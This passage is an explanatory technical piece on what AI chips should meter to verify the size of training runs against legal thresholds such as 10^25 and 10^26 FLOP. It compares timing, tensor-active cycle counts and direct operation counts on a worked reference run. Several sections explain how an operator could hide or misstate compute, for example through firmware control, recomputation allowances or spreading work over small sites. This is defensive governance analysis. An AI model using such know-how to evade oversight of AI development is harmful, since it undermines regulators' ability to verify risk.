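# Choosing what AI chips should meter to reveal the size of a training run

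## What a compute meter must show, and how training uses a chip

A compute meter is a counter in or beside an AI chip that records how much work the chip has done, so that an outside party can judge whether the chip helped train a very large model. Training sets a model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that its output depends on. Nearly all of training is arithmetic, and the size of a training run is usually measured by the total amount of that arithmetic, called the training compute. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second.

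Nobody has yet built a compute meter that a regulator could rely on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty hardware mechanisms for readiness and put on-chip metering among those that still need research and development. So the designer must first decide whether to record running time, operations, memory use, bytes sent between chips, or energy. The choice depends on what number the verifier (the party that reads the meter) wants from the operator (the party that runs the chips), and on what a chip physically does while it trains.

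### Why regulators count operations

Interest in compute goes back to scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a neural network's performance follows a power law in the compute, data and parameters that go into it. Developers acted on this finding. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of the largest training runs at more than fourfold a year over the preceding decade. The paper also points out that chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms.

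*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, adds some practical reasons. A developer can estimate compute before training starts and knows it before release. Compute rises with spending, so a threshold covers the richest developers and spares university groups. A cloud company could also, in principle, check the figure without looking at the model.

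The same study acknowledges that the link between compute and capability has weakened, and later evidence supports this. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some took much less, including models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. OpenAI seems to have used more compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, citing the *New York Times*, puts the training of GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP.

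In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the Anthropic figures really bad news for international agreements that rest on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, which may still be a lot. Either way, a meter can show that a run was large, but a small run doesn't establish that the model is safe. Designers should also expect the legal threshold to change, which is a good reason for the meter to report a quantity and let the verifier compare it with the threshold.

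### The thresholds in force

From October 2023 until its revocation in January 2025, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Ansari recounts that the order also set a reporting threshold for cloud companies, at clusters with more than 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 Gbit/s.

The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025.

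California uses 10^26 in its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Anthropic, *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, 2025). South Korea's AI Basic Act followed on 22 January. It uses 10^26 as one of several criteria, along with state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The Korean ministry is generally deferring fines for at least the first year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. New York has enacted the same figure in its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (law-firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

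There are proposals both to raise and to lower these thresholds. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a US federal threshold of 10^25, while a July 2026 House bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan), keeps 10^26.

The wording of the laws matters as much as the exponent when designing a meter. SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a meter that counts only floating-point operations could undercount. The law also adds any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training on a finished model) to the original run, so the total can build up over many months and perhaps across several clusters. Erben and colleagues would exclude abandoned experiments and the generation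 of synthetic training data from the total, although a recital of the AI Act mentions synthetic data among the things to include.

A counter on a chip adds up all operations and cannot sort them into these legal categories, so its total is at best an upper bound on the figure in the statute. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate two jobs: checking that chips were used as declared, and checking that a known data centre had no other large, undeclared use. An upper bound can be enough for the second job, which they call compute accounting. If all the chips in a building performed fewer than 10^26 operations in total in a year, then nobody carried out a 10^26-operation run there that year, whatever the chips were doing. The first job is harder because the verifier has to tie a reading to a particular run.

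Ansari finds that the EU, American and British arrangements all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. Once there is a check, it will need to be precise, because a sharp threshold gives firms a reason to stop just below it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* records this worry about SB 53. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison in which the two standard ways of estimating training compute from outside, with some inputs guessed, differed by up to a factor of two. With an error that large, a reading of 7 × 10^25 operations could come from a run of 1.4 × 10^26.

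### One training step on one chip

A developer trains a large model on thousands of chips, each of which repeats the same short cycle, called a step, a few million times. Each step uses four parts of the chip. The tensor cores do almost all of the arithmetic by multiplying small matrices, and general-purpose arithmetic units do the rest. High-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor, holds the weights and the working data. The interconnect carries data to other chips. On NVIDIA's H100, NVLink connects the chip to others in the same server, PCIe connects it to the host computer, and a network connects it to other servers.

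The step begins with the forward pass. The chip reads the weights of the model's first layer from memory, and the tensor cores multiply them by the numbers that represent a batch of text, which is split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The result feeds the next layer, and so on through the last, which produces a prediction for each token. The software then computes how far off the predictions were.

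The number of operations in a forward pass follows from the rule for multiplying matrices. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mnk operations, because each of the mn results needs k multiplications and about k additions. In one layer, m is the number of tokens and the k × n matrix holds the weights, so the layer takes about two operations per weight per token. A forward pass through a model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N operations per token.

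The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that it takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because each layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of one. The first gives the gradient of the weights, which indicates in which direction and how strongly to change them, and the second gives the error signal that the layer below needs. The backward pass therefore takes 4N operations per token.

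Developers usually run many copies of the model in parallel, each on different text, and the chips must exchange and average the copies' gradients before updating any weights. If the model is too big for one chip, each chip holds only a piece of it, so the chips must also exchange data during the forward and backward passes. The tensor cores sit idle during any communication that the software cannot overlap with computation.

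The chip updates the weights at the end of each step. It reads each weight, its gradient and some running averages, then writes back the new weight. This takes some tens of operations per parameter, regardless of how many tokens the step contains. With 16 million tokens in a step, the forward and backward passes take 96 million operations per parameter, so the update adds a negligible amount.

Adding the two passes gives 6N operations per token, and multiplying by the number of training tokens D gives the rule that most of the field uses:

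C = 6ND

where C is the training compute. Erben and colleagues tested it on Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters. The rule gives 3.8 × 10^25, and a detailed count that allows for text length gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

The 6ND rule undercounts compute for very long text because it leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, whose compute grows with the square of the text's length. The rule can also mislead for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N must be the number of active parameters. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a guide to compute accounting, gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters in total but only 37 billion active for any one token. Using the total for N would overstate the run's compute by a factor of about 18.

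A meter's specification must also define how to count operations. Chips perform a multiplication and an addition together as one instruction, which manufacturers count as two operations and some software profilers count as one, as Epoch AI warns. Without a fixed definition, readings may be off by a factor of two even if nobody cheats.

### What current chips already count

Ansari, drawing on an analysis by the research organisation RAND, lists counters that the H100 already has for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, NVLink traffic, PCIe traffic and power. These correspond roughly to the stages of a training step as follows.

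| Stage of the step | Model operations per token | Parts most at work | Existing counters that should register it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 2N | Tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory | Operations, instructions, memory accesses, power |
| Backward pass | 4N | Tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory | Operations, instructions, memory accesses, power |
| Exchange between chips | Negligible | Interconnect | NVLink and PCIe traffic |
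| Weight update | Negligible | General-purpose units, high-bandwidth memory | Instructions, memory accesses |

Every candidate quantity has some counter to start from. But engineers designed these counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter that must withstand an adversary, because software reads them through firmware that was not designed to resist tampering. Cloud companies also record chip-hours, chip types, network layout, power draw and bandwidth for billing and fraud detection.

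A chip's counter records executed operations, meaning all those the chip carries out, including padding and repeated work. Its total is normally higher than the figure from the 6ND rule, which covers only model operations, those the training algorithm requires. SB 53 refers to a model "trained using a quantity of computing power", which could mean either count. Until a regulator chooses one, two parties can honestly report different figures for the same run.

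The same ambiguity affects utilisation, which is the number of operations a chip performs as a share of what it could have done at peak throughput in the same time. Engineers call it model FLOP utilisation when they count model operations and hardware FLOP utilisation when they count executed ones. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range of model FLOP utilisation for language models.

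### Two kinds of operator

How far a verifier can trust a counter depends on who runs the machine. A cloud tenant controls only the software it runs on the rented chips, while the cloud company controls the firmware, the host computer, the network and the building. If the cloud company is honest, it can read the counters without the tenant's help, and the tenant can mislead the verifier only by disguising its workload or splitting it across several providers.

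An owner controls the whole machine. It can replace drivers and firmware, open the server, rewire the network, and answer the verifier's queries itself. The party under inspection therefore controls the whole read path, meaning the hardware and software through which a counter's value reaches the verifier. The largest developers are increasingly in this position, and so is any state. For international agreements, Baker and colleagues require methods that work even against states determined to conceal a violation. Ansari would accept hardware that shows signs of tampering, on the model of nuclear inspections, because no one can promise tamper-proof hardware.

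Some customers fall between tenant and owner, such as a laboratory that rents an entire data centre and controls the firmware. An auditor should classify a customer by what it can change, because that determines what it could do to a counter. The auditor should therefore treat this laboratory as an owner, even if the contract calls it a tenant.

### Three tests for a counter

The first test is whether the reading follows training scale. If one run takes twice as many model operations as another, its reading should be about twice as high. The reading should not change much when the developer changes only the chip, the software or the number format. A counter can fail this test even when nobody is trying to cheat.

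The second is how hard the reading is to falsify, which may differ between a tenant and an owner. An operator has an obvious reason to understate the reading, but one with a secret run also has a reason to overstate the size of a declared run, so that the declared work seems to explain everything the chips did. A good counter has to resist both kinds of falsification.

The third test is how little the reading reveals about customers. O'Gara and colleagues count government surveillance and leaks of trade secrets among the risks of putting such mechanisms in chips at all. This test is in tension with the first. A verifier who knew N and D could work out the model operations of most runs to within a few per cent and would hardly need a chip counter, but developers guard those numbers, and the verifier would have to trust the figures they gave. Erben and colleagues prefer measurement from the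 hardware partly because they judge utilisation figures to be less sensitive than a model's design and dataset size.

### The reference run

An invented training run lets us compare the candidates on the same numbers. Its figures are round and put the run exactly on the 10^26 line.

| Reference run (invented) | |
|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 500 billion, all active |
| Training tokens (D) | 33.3 trillion |
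| Model operations | 10^26 |
| Number format | BF16 (16 bits per number) |
| Chips | 32,768 H100s |
| Peak throughput per chip | 989 TFLOP/s (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) |
| Utilisation | 40%, counting model operations |
| Chips per model copy | 128, hence 256 copies |
| Tokens per step | 16 million, hence 62,500 per copy |

The size comes from the 6ND rule:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.33 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 FLOP

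At 40% utilisation each chip delivers 0.4 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 3.96 × 10^14 model operations per second. The chip-time is then

10^26 ÷ (3.96 × 10^14) ≈ 2.53 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 70 million chip-hours

A single H100 would take about 8,000 years to do this work, and 32,768 of them would take about 2,140 hours, or 89 days. Training on 33.3 trillion tokens at 16 million tokens per step requires about 2.1 million steps, so each step takes about 3.7 seconds.

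Each chip performs about 1.5 × 10^15 model operations per step. At peak throughput, the tensor cores would finish these in 1.5 seconds. At 40% utilisation they take 2.2 seconds longer, because they wait for memory or for other chips, or work below their peak rate.

The reference run is hypothetical but fairly ordinary. It uses twice as many chips as Meta used for Llama 3.1 (16,384 H100s) and performs about 2.6 times as many operations. It lasts 89 days, within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as typical of leading models. NVIDIA has since released faster chips, and the same run would need fewer chip-hours on them.

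The run would pass the European threshold of 10^25 operations after nine days. The cluster would have fallen below the cloud-reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, because 32,768 chips at their BF16 peak reach only 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, a third of that threshold. A verifier who read only one of the chips at the end would find about 3 × 10^21 model operations. Any H100 that had spent three months at the same rate on small unrelated jobs would show the same total, so evidence of a large run has to come from many chips together.

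## Timing the chip or counting its operations

The reference run took 10^26 model operations and 70 million chip-hours. A verifier that can't see the model has three ways to estimate the operations from the chips. It can time the chips and assume they ran at full speed, count the clock cycles in which the tensor cores were working, or count the operations themselves.

### Peak throughput times running time

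The first method needs only one multiplication:

operations ≤ number of chips × peak throughput × running time

The reference run used 2.53 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At the H100's peak BF16 speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, that gives 2.5 × 10^26 operations, two and a half times the true figure, because utilisation was 40%. An H100 runs twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, so a verifier who doesn't know the number format must assume FP8, which gives 5 × 10^26 operations.

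This error goes in only one direction. A chip cannot exceed its peak, so the result is a ceiling as long as the verifier has the right number of chips, the right hours and the right peak. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a study by NVIDIA engineers, derive the H100's peak from its design. The chip has 132 cores, the tensor cores in each perform 4,096 BF16 operations per cycle, and their clock reaches at most 1,830 MHz:

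132 × 4,096 × (1.83 × 10^9) ≈ 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s

Other parts of the chip can run at 1,980 MHz. Using that clock speed in the formula would overstate the peak by 8%, which is harmless when the peak serves only as an upper limit. Understating the peak would be a problem, because the chip could then exceed the supposed limit. Baker and colleagues warn that a chip maker could collude with the operator, especially if both are in the same country. They suggest comparing the chip with known reference chips or, for more precision, stripping it down layer by layer and scanning it.

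Timing a chip needs no new circuitry inside it. Baker and colleagues would put electricity meters on the power supply to each server and add tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Running chips leaves many physical traces, so an operator would have trouble hiding chip-hours on a large scale.

Chip-hours don't track the size of a training run very well. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics model that trained on 256 H100s with a debugging option left on by mistake. Every exchange between chips had to wait for a slow check on the host computers, and the tensor cores were idle for most of each step. Utilisation rose by a factor of 2.5 once the team removed the option, so a meter that timed the chips would have recorded about 2.5 times as many chip-hours for the same work before the fix.

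Even a chip that never waits usually falls short of its peak. In another of their tests, an H100 multiplied large BF16 matrices without a break, and its clock averaged 1,352 MHz, about a quarter below the maximum, because the chip slows down to stay within its power and temperature limits.

### Counting tensor-active cycles

NVIDIA's chips already have a counter for the share of cycles in which the tensor cores are executing instructions. Pedersen and colleagues based their measure on this counter because they needed to see utilisation across a whole fleet, but only about 20% of the workloads reported it.

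They justify watching the tensor cores alone by the difference in speed. On the H100, a core's general-purpose units manage 256 operations per cycle in 32-bit numbers, against 4,096 in 16-bit numbers on the tensor cores. Matrix multiplication also makes up 99.8% of the operations in a typical transformer layer, according to earlier research that they cite. Their measure is

utilisation ≈ (tensor-active cycles ÷ all cycles) × (actual clock ÷ maximum clock)

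The first factor measures how much of the time the tensor cores were busy, and the second corrects for a slow clock, which runs fewer cycles per second. The result is called Overall FLOP Utilization because it covers all executed operations, not just model operations.

A meter needs a total, so we multiply by peak throughput and running time. The clock speed and the count of all cycles then cancel out:

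executed operations ≈ tensor-active cycles × operations per cycle per core × number of cores

A purpose-built meter that added up active cycles would not have to record the clock speed. In the reference run, each chip performs 3.05 × 10^21 model operations. Dividing by 132 × 4,096 operations per cycle gives about 5.6 × 10^15 active cycles per chip, if the chip does nothing beyond the model operations. The verifier still has to know the number format, because the chip performs twice as many operations per cycle in FP8.

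These numbers determine how wide the counter must be. A counter that is too narrow fills up and starts again from zero, so its reading is far too low.

| What the counter adds up | Total per chip in the reference run | Bits needed | Time for a 64-bit counter to fill at full BF16 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active cycles, averaged over the cores | 5.6 × 10^15 | 53 | About 320 years |
| Active cycles, summed over the cores | 7.4 × 10^17 | 60 | About 2.4 years |
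| Single operations | 3.05 × 10^21 | 72 | About 5 hours |

A 32-bit counter of average cycles would fill up in just over two seconds. A counter of operations needs about 80 bits to last the life of a chip if it counts them singly, but a smaller one would do if it counted in larger units, such as a billion operations.

The meter should also add up the readings from all 132 cores, rather than multiply one core's reading by 132, because work doesn't always spread evenly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide*, ran a matrix multiplication on 64 cores of an H100. Its 114 blocks of work didn't divide evenly among them, and 50 cores stayed busy 1.8 times as long as the other 14. Multiplying the reading from one of those 14 by 64 would have underestimated the total by nearly 40%.

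### How accurate the cycle count is

Pedersen and colleagues first tested their measure on matrix multiplications, which require exactly 2mnk operations. The chip often executes more than that because software divides the result into rectangular tiles. If the matrix doesn't fill the last tile, the software pads it with zeros, which the tensor cores also multiply. A matrix with 4,200 rows and tiles of 256 rows needs 17 tiles, so the chip computes 4,352 rows, or 3.6% too many. Newer software also groups tiles into clusters and rounds up again.

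In measurements on the H100 and the newer GB200, this padding added 2–3% on average and at most 9% for matrices of at least 4,096 on a side whose dimensions were multiples of 128. For awkward dimensions, it added around 5% on average and at most about 12%. Padding could exceed 50% for matrices below 512 on a side, but large training runs rarely use matrices that small.

Next they ran 500 multiplications of random size for each of seven combinations of chip and number format, for five minutes each, and compared the counter's utilisation reading with the true figure. The table gives the average error in percentage points, before and after a correction for padding. TF32 is a shortened version of 32-bit numbers, and NVFP4 is a 4-bit format.

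| Chip and format | Uncorrected error | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.90 | 0.06 |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 |
| H100, FP8 | 1.58 | 0.07 |
| GB200, FP16 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 |
| GB200, FP8 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GB200, NVFP4 | 1.21 | 1.15 |

On the H100, padding explains almost all of the error. But correcting for it requires an operation count from a detailed profiler, so a verifier with only the cycle counter cannot apply the correction. On the GB200, the corrected estimate is about one point too low, probably because sampling the counters 10,000 times a second adds overhead. Because the estimate can be slightly low, using it as a ceiling requires a small safety margin.

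Sampling the clock speed added very little error. NVIDIA's monitoring software averages tensor activity over each interval but reads the clock speed at only one instant, and that speed ranged from 1,201 to 1,558 MHz in the H100 test above. To measure the error, the team recorded a GB200 every second for 3,000 seconds and then discarded most of the readings. With one reading every 30 seconds, the utilisation estimate of around 55% was still accurate to within 0.22 percentage points, at 95% confidence.

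The counter is harder to check on real training jobs, because nobody knows the true figure. Pedersen and colleagues examined 608 jobs that an NVIDIA research group ran on 8 to 5,888 H100s over two weeks in August and September 2025. They compared the counter's readings with the model FLOP utilisation reported by Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training framework, which calculates operations from a formula based on the model's design. The averages were almost identical, at 25.0% for the counter and 25.1% for the framework. Across individual jobs, however, the correlation was only 0.53, and the two figures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points.

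The largest gaps came from errors in how the framework counted operations. One job used 288 chips to train a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. The model compressed its data from 2,048 numbers per token to 512 before passing it to the experts, but the framework's formula used 2,048 for the experts' work. The formula therefore overstated the operations about threefold and gave a utilisation of 54%, making the job look like one of the best in the fleet. The counter showed 26%, and the corrected formula gave 18%. A second error, in models that mix several kinds of layer, had produced a utilisation of 24.5% when the counter showed 15.6%.

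Without the 82 affected jobs, the correlation rises to 0.78. This scoring slightly favors the counter, because the team looked for mistakes where the disagreement was largest and then removed those jobs. But the mistakes were real, and a later run of a similar mixed-layer model, with the formula corrected, agreed with the counter to within a point. Self-reported figures can be wrong even when developers have no reason to mislead anyone, as here, where the developers' own software was off by a factor of three.

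For a compute meter, error matters more as a share of the reading than in percentage points. In the groups of jobs with 768 chips or more, the average gap was 0.3 to 4.1 points on utilisations of 12% to 35%, or roughly 2% to 12% of the reported figure. An error of 12% would put the reference run anywhere between 0.88 × 10^26 and 1.12 × 10^26 operations.

The study's closest match to the reference run is a language model trained on 6,144 GB200s, with 711 hours of data across 174 jobs. The counter's and the framework's figures had a correlation of 0.718 moment by moment and 0.977 when averaged over each job. The two figures also agreed to within a point on average, which rules out a large constant bias that the correlation would not show.

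During the same run, the developers switched from a mix of BF16, FP8 and NVFP4 to BF16 alone while debugging. Operations per second stayed about the same, but tensor utilisation rose because each operation took more cycles. This suited NVIDIA, which wanted an efficiency measure, but a meter that reports only active cycles would show an increase in work when there was none. The operators cooperated in all of these tests, so we can learn about accuracy from the results, but very little about resistance to tampering.

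### Counting the operations directly

A direct count records how many arithmetic instructions of each kind the chip executes and multiplies each by the number of operations it performs. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of AI workloads on small devices, used this formula with NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Compute:

operations = 2 × fused multiply-adds + multiplications + additions

It applied a further factor of 2,048 to tensor instructions, based on the tensor cores of NVIDIA's Ampere generation. No single factor works for every chip. Pedersen and colleagues describe a tensor instruction on the older Volta chips that performs 8,192 operations, and an Ampere instruction that multiplies tiles of 16 × 8 × 16 and performs 4,096. A meter would need a table of factors for each chip and instruction, and the verifier would have to check the table.

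The count can be extremely precise with the right factors. Pedersen and colleagues used the tile sizes of NVIDIA's main matrix software to predict how many operations it would perform, including padding. The profiler's count was within 1,000 operations of their prediction in every case they tested, while a single large multiplication takes trillions of operations.

| | Peak throughput × time | Tensor-active cycles | Direct count |
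|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware needed | A trusted clock and a list of chips | An existing counter with a secure read path | A counter for each type of instruction, with a secure read path |
| Error relative to model operations | Always high | High from recomputation and padding; low if the verifier assumes too slow a format | High from recomputation and padding |
| Reference run, model operations only | 2.5 × 10^26 in BF16, 5 × 10^26 if FP8 is possible | 10^26 in BF16, 2 × 10^26 if FP8 is possible | 10^26 |
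| Reference run with full recomputation, same running time | Unchanged | 1.33 × 10^26 in BF16, 2.67 × 10^26 if FP8 is possible | 1.33 × 10^26 |

Compared with a cycle count, a direct count of operations mainly adds information about the number format, which accounts for a factor of two on the H100. It doesn't bring the verifier any closer to knowing the number of model operations.

### Recomputation, padding and the declared total

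Padding usually adds a few per cent to the operation count, but recomputation can add a third. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and storing them for every layer takes a lot of memory. Developers therefore often discard most of them and recalculate them during the backward pass. If they do this for the whole model, each token needs a second forward pass of 2N operations, which raises the total from 6N to 8N.

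Pedersen and colleagues found a discrepancy in utilisation figures for a video-generation model trained on 256 GB200s. The framework reported 26% and the counter 34%. The framework's formula had left out the recomputed forward pass, and including it raised the framework's figure to 33%.

Engineers deliberately leave recomputation out of model operations. *Performance metrics*, a page in the documentation of Google's training framework MaxText, explains that hardware counts depend on how a programmer implemented the model, and that more operations on the chip don't mean more progress in training. But model operations depend on conventions too. When a language model relates each token only to earlier ones, half of the attention calculations are unnecessary. MaxText used to count them and now doesn't. It estimates that attention is about 10% of all operations for texts of 8,000 tokens and may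 be about 90% at 128,000, so for very long texts this choice could nearly halve the total.

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10^25 model operations, the European threshold. Recomputing the whole forward pass multiplies the total by 1.33, and matrices with awkward dimensions add another 12%. The chips therefore execute about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, so an accurate counter would show about 50% more than the developer honestly declared.

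Compute accounting has to reconcile the two. One of the methods that Baker and colleagues propose allows the operator a fixed ratio of executed to model operations:

executed operations accounted for = declared model operations × allowed ratio

With an assumed ratio of 1, the developer in this example can explain 10^25 operations and comes under suspicion for the other 5 × 10^24. A ratio of 1.5 accounts for all of them, but it also lets a developer who doesn't recompute anything use the extra operations for something else. This allowance grows with the run, and on the reference run it would be 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the European threshold. Baker and colleagues would have operators agree to stay under the assumed ratio. They acknowledge that forbidding recomputation altogether would make training considerably less efficient.

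They also describe a version that uses chip-hours:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

With only chip-hours to go on, the verifier has to guess the utilisation, and guesses high so that an unusually efficient operator can't hide extra computation. If it assumes 50% for the reference run, the declared 10^26 operations would take 56 million of the 70 million chip-hours. The other 14 million would be enough for a secret run of 2.5 × 10^25 operations at the same utilisation. An operator who achieved only 40% has no way to show that the declared run used them. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a utilisation that operators can reach in practice, and helping them to reach it.

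The ratio of executed to model operations seems the easier of the two to determine, because it has known causes and a verifier can measure it on a sample. Baker and colleagues propose re-running portions of a declared workload under a profiler or with hardware counters, on machines that protect the developer's secrets. A few profiled steps would show how much the developer recomputes and pads, so the verifier could set the ratio for that run instead of using one figure for everybody. The verifier would still need evidence that the rest of the run used the same settings.

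### What it costs to read detailed counters

Detailed profiling is far too slow to leave on for a whole run. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used performance counters to check the size of a model running on a chip without seeing the model itself. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that Wave reads 24 counters through Nsight Compute and adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. With that overhead, the 89-day reference run would take between 3 and 13 years. *HPC AI500* (2020), which presents a benchmark for AI on supercomputers, found that NVIDIA's previous profiler slowed programs down by a factor of hundreds.

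Wave's code release, sept-usc's *Wave*, measures these slowdowns on inference, and training may slow down more or less. The slowdown matters much less for a sample, because one step of the reference run would take between 48 seconds and a little over three minutes instead of 3.7 seconds.

A dedicated counter would probably avoid the overhead, because most of it seems to come from the profiler and not from the counting. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the overhead to Nsight Compute, which NVIDIA designed for debugging individual kernels (the small programs that run on the chip). Wang and colleagues explain that the H100 can count 2,785 kinds of event but has few registers to count them in, so the profiler can count only some of them at a time. The driver sets what each register counts, the kernel runs, and the system copies the values back to the host computer. To count more events than the registers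 can hold, the profiler has to run the kernel again.

A fixed counter of tensor operations would avoid all of this. It would always count the same event while the chip worked, and software would read it occasionally. Pedersen and colleagues report negligible overhead for the existing tensor-activity counter, and Rahman and Tajdari found no measurable overhead from polling nine simpler readings, such as power and temperature, once a second. *Penrose* (Davies 2025), a proposal from an NVIDIA engineer, would collect performance counters from chips all over the world at full speed without changing the hardware. None of these is a secure count of operations, but it is fairly safe to infer from them that a dedicated counter would also add little overhead.

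Fixing the counted event in hardware also helps with security. In the system that Wang and colleagues describe, the driver decides what each register counts, so an owner who controls the driver could make it count something else. Security measures may also have drawbacks. One proposed design puts a separate guarded processor between the chip and all its inputs and outputs, and Ansari notes that nobody has published how this would affect performance.

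The larger drawback of a dedicated counter is that it would take years to deploy. Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate in *Part II* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees that a new feature would take one to four years to reach all leading chip designs, and that older chips would stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start. New firmware that reads the existing counters could arrive much sooner, but they warn that physical attacks can defeat the checks that protect firmware.

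### When a ceiling is enough

Timing alone can often give an upper bound good enough for compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre's operator could account for the chip-hours used by its declared work, then show that too few remain for a violation.

An H100 at its FP8 peak can perform about 6.2 × 10^22 operations in a year, so it would take 1,600 of them to reach 10^26 in that time, and 160 to reach 10^25. If an operator has fewer chips than that, an inventory is enough to show that it can't reach those totals within a year, and the chips don't need internal counters. The limit has to apply to all of an operator's chips together, since Scher and Thiergart expect anyone hiding a large run to spread it over many small sites.

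The ceiling from timing soon becomes useless for a big cluster. Suppose the 32,768 H100s of the reference run had spent their 89 days serving customers at 5% utilisation. They would have executed about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, but timing would still give a ceiling of 5 × 10^26, and the operator would have no way to show that it had stayed below the 10^26 line. Counting active cycles solves this. Even if the verifier assumes that every active cycle was FP8, the total is 2.5 × 10^25, well below the line. For most large data centres, the existing tensor-activity counter with a secure read path would probably be enough.

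The verifier needs a direct count of operations when a factor-of-two error could change the conclusion, or when it has to match the chips' work to a declared run. Even a direct count may not settle whether a run close to the threshold exceeds it, because chips can execute more operations than the model requires. If a run requires 8 × 10^25 model operations but the chips execute 50% more, the count is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold of 10^26. Better hardware would not change that count. Either the law has to specify that it means executed operations, or the verifier has to establish the ratio of executed to model operations for that run. Under the first option, a developer who recomputes intermediate results to save memory would reach the threshold sooner with the same model.

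## Which arithmetic units to cover and how to add up number formats

A count of operations is complete only if the meter covers every arithmetic unit that could be used for training. To get a single total, the designer also has to decide how much a 4-bit operation counts relative to a 16-bit one. Neither choice is simple, because each chipmaker builds different units and developers now mix number formats within a single training step.

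### The units that can do training arithmetic

A meter that works only on NVIDIA's chips would miss a large part of the industry. Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures* that Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, that Anthropic runs Claude on over a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, and that OpenAI and Meta have each committed to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips. All of these chips have a fast unit for multiplying matrices and slower units for everything else.

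| Hardware | Matrix unit | Other arithmetic units |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Tensor cores | General floating-point and integer units |
| AMD Instinct | Matrix cores | Vector and scalar units |
| Google TPU | Matrix multiply unit | Vector and scalar units |
| Amazon Trainium | Tensor engine | Vector, scalar and general-purpose engines |
| Network switches | None | Adders that combine data passing through |

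Chip makers' tools differ in what they measure. NVIDIA's profiler has a separate counter of tensor operations for each number format, and Pedersen and colleagues used these counters to measure padding. AMD's documentation also lists counters of matrix operations by format. The standard monitoring tools for TPUs and Trainium mainly report how busy each core is, as a percentage. To turn that percentage into a total, the verifier needs a peak throughput figure from Google or Amazon, which operate the chips as well as make them.

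Switches are on the list because some of them do arithmetic. When many copies of a model average their gradients, a switch can add the numbers as they pass through, so the chips don't have to. In the reference run, adding up the gradients of 256 copies takes 255 additions per parameter per step:

255 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.1 × 10^6 steps) ≈ 2.7 × 10^20 operations

That is about 0.0003% of the run, and a switch that can only combine numbers cannot multiply matrices, so a meter of operations can leave it out.

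### How much an uncounted unit could hide

An uncounted unit matters in proportion to its share of the chip's peak throughput. The ceiling that timing gives for a whole chip can also be calculated for a single unit by using that unit's peak instead of the chip's.

Suppose that a meter on the H100 covers only the tensor cores. In each core, the general units perform 256 operations per cycle in FP32, the ordinary 32-bit format, against the tensor cores' 4,096 in BF16. At 1,980 MHz, the peak of the general units is

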